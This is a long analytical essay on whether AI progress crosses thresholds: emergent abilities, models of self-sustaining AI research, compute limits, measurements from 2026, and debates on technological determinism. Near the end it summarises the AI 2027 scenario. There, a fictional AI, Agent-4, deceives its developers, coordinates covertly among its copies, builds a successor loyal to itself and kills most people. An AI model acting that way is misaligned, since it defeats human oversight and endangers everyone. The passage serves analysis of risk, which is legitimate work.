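The case for thresholds would be stronger if abilities appeared suddenly at a definite scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) reported that many did. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. But the jumps, if they were real, came at different amounts of training computation in different models. On a test of arithmetic with numbers of up to three digits, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until their training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then the scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much. Some smaller versions of another Google model, PaLM, succeeded at tasks that models with more training computation failed.

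Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for answers that were nearly right, most of the sudden jump disappeared.

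The jump still matters to someone who uses the model. A bank cannot use a sum with one wrong digit, so for the bank the ability does arrive quite suddenly. But a forecaster who tracks p can predict it, and where it arrives depends on how many wrong sums the bank will accept.

The same arithmetic applies to the long tasks that METR measures. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1 percent of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 0.1 percent, it has the same chance of finishing about 690. A modest-looking gain in reliability can therefore make much longer jobs possible, although this calculation simplifies real systems, which sometimes notice and correct their errors.

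More recent evidence suggests that sharp changes come from new methods at least as often as from scale. Alexander finds only two clear bends in the trends he examined. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of task that AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024. The second bend came when developers introduced reasoning models and did not result from a training run passing some total amount of computation.

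The work of Gundlach and colleagues also gives a reason to expect surprises. A method that helps a small model only a little, or even hurts it, may help a large one a great deal. Researchers who test new ideas only in small models may discard such a method without learning what it could do. If someone does try it in a large model, abilities could improve abruptly at an amount of computation that earlier models had already passed.

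## The point at which AI research could sustain itself

Many forecasters now look for a feedback threshold rather than a fixed amount of computation. This is the point at which AI improves AI research enough for progress to speed up without added human effort. Reaching it depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Most objections to counting operations do not apply to it, because nobody has to know how the brain works or how much computation a task needs.

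### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

Von Neumann described a threshold of this kind in lectures on self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. Living things reproduce, and some of their descendants have become more complex, so offspring don't have to be simpler than their parents. We might expect machines to become simpler with each generation, because a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the product as well as the tools to make it, which would make it more complicated than the product. A car factory, for example, is more complicated than a car.

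Von Neumann solved the puzzle with a design in four parts: a builder that can make any machine from written instructions, a copier that duplicates instructions, a controller that operates the other two, and the instructions themselves. If the instructions describe the builder, copier and controller, the machine can build all three, copy the instructions and put the copy inside the offspring, which can then do the same. If someone adds the description of an extra device to the instructions, the machine builds a copy of itself plus the device, so the offspring is more complex than the original. He concluded that below a critical level of complexity, machines can make only simpler machines, while above it the process can become explosive.

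He had no exact measure of this complexity, and counting parts does not provide one. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a pattern of 86 grid cells that copies itself but can't build anything else. A much larger machine can't reproduce if it has no copier.

In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, Turing compared minds to atomic piles, the early name for nuclear reactors. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

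If each idea leads to m further ideas on average and m is below 1, one idea eventually leads to a total of 1/(1 − m) ideas, counting itself. The total is 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. If m is above 1, the total has no limit, though the difference is hard to see at first when m is close to 1. At m = 1.01, the number of new ideas per round takes seventy rounds to double.

A larger mass of uranium helps sustain a chain reaction because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes, but there is no single critical mass. A bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms, and surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons can cut this by more than half. More computing power may similarly help AI research sustain itself, but the amount needed may depend on how people use it.

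In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at all intellectual activities, because designing machines is one of those activities. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

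The argument leaves out how much better each machine is than the last and how long each takes to design. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better still, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than 22 percent better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the same objection to Good in general terms, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else slows the loop.

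*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes self-sustaining AI research as a process that can include people, AI systems, automatic tests and computers, so it need not be one program rewriting itself. It also warns that AI can do a growing share of research without the improvements sustaining one another.

### The feedback model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. It can be written as

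growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the level AI has reached, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the growth rate, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless research effort increases.

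As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, R rises with A, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers or more capable ones. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β) and growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β. This condition does not include A or the amount of computation.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes one year:

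| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | The eleventh doubling takes | The first ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 4 years | 20.2 years |

In the first row, the doublings take 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ... years. This series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), so infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 years. Like the population equation of 1960, the model reaches infinity at a definite date, so it must fail before then. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI does all its own research.

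Full automation is therefore not enough to cross the threshold, and it may not be necessary. When AI does only part of the research, R usually rises more slowly than A. If doubling A raises R by only 50%, growth still accelerates as long as λ is more than 1.7 times β.

Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar condition in terms that recall Turing's atomic pile. He divides the gain that one generation of AI passes on to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of small improvements grow from one generation to the next if this reproduction number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In his basic model, spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing the number. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that AI has crossed the threshold, and a system that has just crossed it may look no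 different from one that hasn't.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call r, from two growth rates. While A grows at a steady rate, the benefit of extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio r is therefore the growth rate of A divided by that of R. If software efficiency tripled every year while research effort doubled, r would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Feedback overcomes the growing difficulty when r is above 1.

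Research can pass this test even where it has become much harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) that keeping up Moore's law required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about forty years, the density of transistors doubled about twenty times and the number of researchers about four times, so r was nearly 5. Chips would have improved faster and faster if each doubling in density had also doubled the number of researchers, but the researchers were people whom companies had to hire.

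*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that writing, printing and digital networks let more people build on earlier results, so progress could accelerate even though each further improvement took more work.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this test to an imagined case in which AI replaces all the researchers who can work remotely, the supply of computers stays fixed, and only the software improves. They compared gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed to run a program of a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced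 ones within months.

Later estimates are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Only one of their three 90 percent intervals lies entirely above 1, and the lowest bound is 0.38.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months of full automation if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it.

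An average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The estimates of r may also be too high, because computing power was growing quickly throughout the period they cover, and some apparent software improvements help only on bigger computers, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. However, most of the estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, which could make them too low.

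### Whether computation would hold research back

The feedback equation leaves out computation, but AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to carry out experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate how many such AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and on one test of AI research, models wrote about 5 × 10^5 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers working eight-hour days. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

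These researchers would still have to test their ideas. How much they could achieve with a fixed number of computers for experiments depends on how well thinking can replace computation, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory with more researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, perhaps by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually have too few computers to work with.

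A standard formula shows how much σ matters. Suppose researchers and computers count equally, and the number of researchers increases a millionfold while the computers stay the same. With σ = 2, total research effort rises about 250,000-fold. With σ = 0.5, it less than doubles. In the second case, adding AI researchers cannot sustain an explosion unless ideas become easier to find as AI advances, which would make β negative. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

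The estimate of σ comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computation is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more of it per researcher. With σ = 2, for example, a company should use four times as much computation per researcher when wages double relative to the price of computation.

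Their first model counts all research computation equally and gives σ = 2.58, so researchers can easily replace computation. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. This model gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

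We cannot tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so changes in that number cannot show up in the second model. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That would be nine times as much for research as for training, although the two sources may not define research in the same way.

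Eth and Davidson expect better software to loosen the constraint by reducing the computation each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same improvements also make training more efficient. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model, developers can run no more experiments than before. Whether better software loosens the constraint therefore depends largely on how reliably researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. If they get better at this, they will need less computation to test each idea.

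Time is also a limit, because the largest training runs can take three months or more. Suppose it takes six months to turn an improvement into a new AI system that helps with research, and each cycle multiplies a gain by 1.5. The gain can then grow at most 2.25-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5), however many researchers the company runs. Developers might shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

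### Measurements from 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists try to calculate whether AI has already crossed the threshold. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. Growth can sustain itself if that gain in turn roughly triples research effort, which works out to about 15 percent more effort for each point.

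The estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 from 2026, which are 16 points apart. It assumes that the earlier model did not make engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required them to become about nine times as productive.

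The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same range. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. The economists set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. If r were 1.4, the threshold would fall to about 11 percent, and at 1.9 to 8 percent, which AI would already have passed. The comparison is rough because Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers, while Cunningham and his co-authors include computation in research effort. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the nine call the calculation a first draft and say they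 cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other measurements track how much of the work AI does but not how much it speeds up research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

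The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74 percent as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger. But even a company that automated 90 percent of its research would be no more than ten times as fast until it also sped up the other 10 percent.

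OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from nearly nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the sharp increase from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is an input to research, so a company could spend this much without making discoveries any faster.

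METR tested the output more directly with NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1 percent gain took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and cost about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

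The contest is a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI system that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly clear the lowest branches and then be of little use higher up. A burst of improvements after a new model arrives therefore doesn't show that the next model will bring another.

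Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their agreement is valuable as expert judgement, but it is not a second measurement, because they rely on the calculation by Cunningham and his co-authors.

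### After the threshold

If AI research crossed the threshold, progress would speed up, at least for a while. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 but falls below it again well before AI reaches general human ability, because further improvements become too hard to find. AI still reaches that level in 13 years instead of 24. In another simulation, the number never reaches 1, but AI reaches general human ability nearly three years earlier. In the most extreme case, AI advances from general human ability to a much higher level in less than six months, compared with 72 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the possibilities and does not offer the dates as forecasts.

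Some limits come from the software itself. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If two stages of training each use half the computation, AI could eliminate nearly all the computation in one stage and still cut the total by only about half. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore treat the distance to the limits of software as a separate quantity from r. That distance helps determine how far progress could go, and r helps determine whether it accelerates.

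More computers could extend the acceleration, and more capable AI might earn the money to buy them. But companies need years to build chip factories, data centres and power supplies, and the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for them. AI might also improve rapidly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at work that needs experience of the physical world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

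Faster machines are also not necessarily more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. A million copies of an average researcher would do a great deal of work but might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would.

The condition for acceleration does not determine who would control the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people may lose control of systems that can fully build their own successors. Even if people keep control, industries with the same amount of feedback can be organized very differently. One closed laboratory might have a reproduction number of 1.2. Two laboratories with numbers of 0.6 each can match it if each also passes on a gain of 0.6 to the other. Both industries are past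 the threshold, but in the first a single company owns the resulting systems, while in the second each company depends on the other to keep sharing.

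## Whether the technology settles what kind of society follows

The last step of the argument is that if machines reach human-level ability and AI research begins to sustain itself, a particular kind of society will result. People who accept this step usually hold some version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which technology follows its own logic and determines social change, from a weaker one, in which society resists but technology has more momentum.

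Determinists disagree about whether to welcome the future they expect. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic assumptions in the writings of MIRI, an institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, and of the investor Marc Andreessen, who trusts free markets to bring prosperity. It also finds them at DAIR, an institute whose researchers expect AI to increase injustice unless communities resist it.

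Both sides of the dispute tend to treat four questions as one: whether a technology comes, when it comes, what form it takes, and who controls it and benefits from it. The history of electric power shows how different the answers can be.

| Question | Electric power |
|---|---|
| Whether | Joseph Swan in Britain and Thomas Edison in the United States both showed working light bulbs in 1879. |
| When | Edison opened a New York power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. |
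| In what form | Edison built networks for direct current, and his rivals won with alternating current. |
| Who benefits | In the mid-1930s most American city homes had electricity but only about one farm in ten did. Federal loans to rural cooperatives then closed most of the gap. |

Someone who knew in 1879 that electric light was coming could not have worked out the other three answers from that.

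### The case that the future is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make an unusually bold case for determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In their view, people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now, and these will include AI that fully replaces human workers. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor.

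Their evidence begins with cases where different people independently made the same invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to extract aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were normal in science and that single ones needed a special explanation. Barnett and his co-founders see the same pattern in AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

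Barnett and his co-founders also compare the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Octopuses and vertebrates similarly evolved camera-like eyes independently. Barnett and his co-founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

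The last part of their argument is that competition makes some technologies hard for countries to refuse. A country can give up nuclear power because coal and gas are close substitutes, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues think AI is more like the weapons, because it could raise productivity in every industry and a country without it would fall far behind. They expect the same pressure to favour full automation over tools that assist workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They accept that people may delay a technology or regulate its use, so their claim is mainly about whether it arrives and in what form.

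In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) describes how competition could make societies alike even if nobody wanted it, a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt and how they organise to use them. Those that adopt powerful technologies grow richer or win wars, and the others must copy them, submit or disappear. Over time, the surviving societies come to resemble one another in the ways that matter for competition. Dafoe thinks determinism can be right at a large scale while people still have plenty of choice at a small one. For example, rivalry may ensure that every great power has railways without determining which towns they pass through.

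### What simultaneous invention can show

A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out everything that nobody invented. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1963) showed that chance could produce similar numbers. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand ripe apples on a tree, then on average about 368 apples are reached for by nobody, 368 by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three. There are three times as many doubles as triples, close to the ratio of 3.5 in Merton and Barber's list. We would therefore see many double discoveries even if people were missing more than a third of the inventions within reach.

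Under the same model, Mechanize's founders have a stronger case that one company's withdrawal makes little difference, but a decision that binds every company could make a large one. If an average of m people reach for each apple, the chance that nobody reaches for a given apple is e^(−m), or about 0.7 percent when m is 5. Many companies are trying to build more capable AI, so m is probably high. If one of five equal teams gives up, m falls to 4 and the chance that nobody succeeds rises only to about 2 percent. If all five instead obey a rule that cuts each team's chance of success by nine tenths, m falls to 0.5 and the chance that nobody succeeds rises to about 61 percent.

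The GPT-4 example is also weaker evidence than it seems. The interval was only two years because developers already had the Transformer. The K computer was fast enough to train GPT-3 years before anyone knew how to do it. Computing power is only one of the requirements for an invention, which can follow quickly once all of them are met.

The telephone, another of the essay's examples, is good evidence that an invention would have come without its inventor. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a very similar design. Bell got the patent, and the company that grew out of it dominated American telephone service for most of the next century, until the government broke it up in 1984. If Gray had got the patent, Americans would still have had telephones, but someone else would have owned the company.

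### What separate societies did differently

The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish includes their similarities but leaves out their differences. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use carts. The usual explanation is that Mexico had no suitable animals to pull them, but Drago rejects this because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to act for individual people, so he and Mechanize's founders each have a business interest in being right. Some societies also became complex without inventions that seem basic elsewhere. *No True Scotland* gives the example of Cahokia, a large Native American city near present-day St Louis, which had a powerful hierarchy but no writing.

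A determinist can answer that carts were less useful on mountain paths, or that the wheel would have spread eventually. Drago objects that such answers make the theory impossible to test, because a determinist can call any invention that a society uses efficient, and say of any other that it was unsuitable or that not enough time has passed. To make the theory testable, Mechanize's founders would have to say beforehand which technologies offer a decisive advantage and how soon they should appear.

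The Mexican case also supports Dafoe. Cortés and his local allies conquered the Aztec capital in 1521, with smallpox killing many of its defenders. Spanish settlers then brought carts. Societies could do without the wheel until a rival arrived with a whole set of other technologies. They may have less room to differ in this way in a world with no isolated continents.

### How strongly rivalry pushes

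The pressure to adopt a technology depends on how large its advantage is and how quickly it arrives. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one adopts a technology and grows by 3 percent a year while the other abstains and grows by 2 percent. After 25 years the adopter is only about 28 percent richer, so the abstainer can be cautious without falling far behind. If AI let the adopter grow by 20 percent a year instead, it would be about 58 times as rich as the abstainer, which could probably not defend itself. Mechanize's argument therefore requires explosive economic growth, which depends on self-sustaining research and on how fast the economy can use the results.

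Rivalry also depends on what governments believe about one another. Suppose a government values the outcome at 4 if both it and its rival hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If racing alone is worth 3, the government should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If racing alone is worth 5, it should race whatever it expects its rival to do. A determinist has to show that governments are in the second situation and will stay there. An official who thinks advanced AI might escape control would put a lower value on racing alone, as would one who expects inspectors to find out and other countries to impose penalties.

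*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of AI systems more powerful and numerous than people could set off an arms race, and notes that many Americans already believe a race is under way. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to be first. Jedlička compares this to a run on a healthy bank, which fails because its customers believe it will. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people's expectation of a technological threshold. Such a break could come before the threshold or without it. A published forecast can therefore bring forward the event it predicts, or provoke enough opposition to delay it.

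Even strong rivalry need not make societies alike. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and electrified industry, but only the United States had competing parties and private companies. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991, so even if competition eventually eliminated it, as a determinist might argue, someone who correctly predicted the technologies of 1950 would have learned little about which political system people would live under for the next forty years.

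The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks invention matters less to national power than most people writing about an AI race assume. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From laboratory to hegemony*, he argues that any economic power transition between the United States and China will depend mainly on how well each spreads AI through its economy over many decades. If so, good schools and adaptable companies may matter as much as the most advanced laboratory, and the first country to pass a threshold may not gain the most.

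### Who gains from a machine

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson collect cases in which who gained from a technology depended on who held power. In medieval England, lords and monasteries often controlled the mills and made people pay to use them. Others could afford to build windmills, but the abbot at Bury St Edmunds had the power to stop them. When a churchman named Herbert built one there in 1191, the abbot ordered him to pull it down because it would compete with the abbey's mills.

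The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separates cotton fibres from seeds. American cotton production rose from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to more than 160 million in 1820. Planters became rich and forced many thousands of enslaved people to move to new plantations further south and west. The number of people enslaved in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The Civil War and a constitutional amendment, not a better machine, changed the legal position of those who picked the cotton. Planters still used the gin after slavery ended, and many of the freed workers remained very poor.

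Acemoglu and Johnson also examine the British Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change partly to unions and wider voting rights, which gave workers more power, and partly to railways and other new industries, which created jobs. Their evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two causes, but it shows that wages can nearly stagnate for two generations while productivity rises.

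Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who worked on early virtual reality, thinks belief in the Singularity conceals this sort of power. In *The Myth Of AI*, he gives the example of translation programs, which rely on huge numbers of translations by people, although the public credits the AI and the money goes to whoever runs the computers. He compares this to a religion in which people make sacrifices for a god and the priests benefit. More recently, according to TechCentral.ie's *Jaron Lanier*, he has suggested thinking of a language model as a collaboration between people, like Wikipedia, except that most of them never agreed to contribute.

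Lanier's account helps show who benefits, because it identifies people whom talk of autonomous machines leaves out. But it gives little reason to think the machines won't come, since companies may profit from a belief that is true. In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt from his 2010 book, he even grants that higher forms of consciousness might arise inevitably over vast stretches of time. He objects there to expecting the Singularity soon, because engineers who do may stop designing technology to serve people and prepare for the Singularity instead.

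*Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, combines the two positions. It agrees with Mechanize that automation is inevitable but argues that the distribution of its effects is not, because that depends on who owns the technology. These claims are consistent, and Mechanize's founders unintentionally give the second some support. Drago quotes Barnett's guess of about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. The company argues that most people would still live well, because governments already redistribute income on a massive scale. Even if full automation were certain, that outcome would depend on voters and governments continuing to choose redistribution after most people's work has lost its value.

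### Whether anyone can choose another path

Drago argues that people can steer technology by developing some inventions earlier than others. His main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels when they were far too expensive to compete, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as sales grew, and solar power now competes with fossil fuels. He says the same about AI, citing OpenAI's start as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and Google's decision to publish the Transformer when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He wants developers to build AI that helps people do their jobs, and to do it soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on it.

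Solar panels succeeded because they eventually became cheap. To compete on the same terms, workers assisted by AI must do work that is worth their wages even when a machine can do the job alone. Suppose an AI system does a job for $2, while a worker using similar AI costs $32. A buyer will choose the worker only if the result is worth at least $30 more, perhaps because the buyer wants a person to take responsibility. The law could also require a person, but competitors in other countries might not face the same rule. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee success. His examples show that people have influenced when technologies arrived and what form they took, but not that anyone can hold back a cheaper alternative permanently.

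Drago also mocks his opponents for recruiting engineers to bring about something they call inevitable. This objection is weak, because Mechanize's founders say that people can hasten full automation. Someone who is certain that a medicine will exist by 2050 can still reasonably work to develop it by 2035.

*Human agency at stake* responds to Ilija Lichkovski, who argues instead that a few people at decisive moments can redirect history. He cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. If small differences like this multiply over time, societies will diverge even when they discover the same laws of physics.

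The central question is whether small differences grow over time. Suppose a decision moves society 1 percent away from its expected path, and the gap grows by 10 percent every year. After fifty years, it is about 117 times as large as at the start. If the gap instead shrinks by 10 percent a year, only about half a percent of it remains. Differences in when an invention arrives often shrink, because if one inventor doesn't make it, another does. Ownership differences often grow, because an early winner can use its profits to buy rivals and influence laws. Petrov's case also shows how much a person's influence depends on their position. He could make a difference because he was the duty officer that night, while nearly everyone else alive could do nothing.

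Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humanity is poorly coordinated today. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he replies to Mechanize that this could change, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose among technologies. He is right that past failures to cooperate do not prove cooperation is impossible. But when a technology may arrive within a few years, his reply helps only if institutions able to make such choices develop first.

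*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how much could depend on one decision. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research and builds a system called Agent-4. In September 2027, staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. After someone leaks their memo in October, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings based on that decision.

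In the race ending, the committee continues because it fears losing its lead over China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, people hand over more and more authority, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the channels that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, confirms that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company, and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read. The United States later reaches an agreement with China, and most people become rich. OpenBrain has the same computers and software in both endings when they diverge, so these don't explain the difference.

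A story cannot prove that the real world works this way, since its authors chose what would follow from each decision. But it does show that people can expect extremely rapid progress, and estimate dates from computing power, without thinking that the technology alone determines the outcome. The scenario is also discouraging for anyone who hopes for democratic choice, because a few people make the decision in both endings, and in the slowdown ending the committee comes to control the most powerful technology in the world.

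### How slowly inventions can spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, their adoption by individuals and firms, and the wider changes in institutions that bring most of the benefit. A threshold in computing power might mark the first stage, but the pace of the others depends on how quickly people and organisations adapt.

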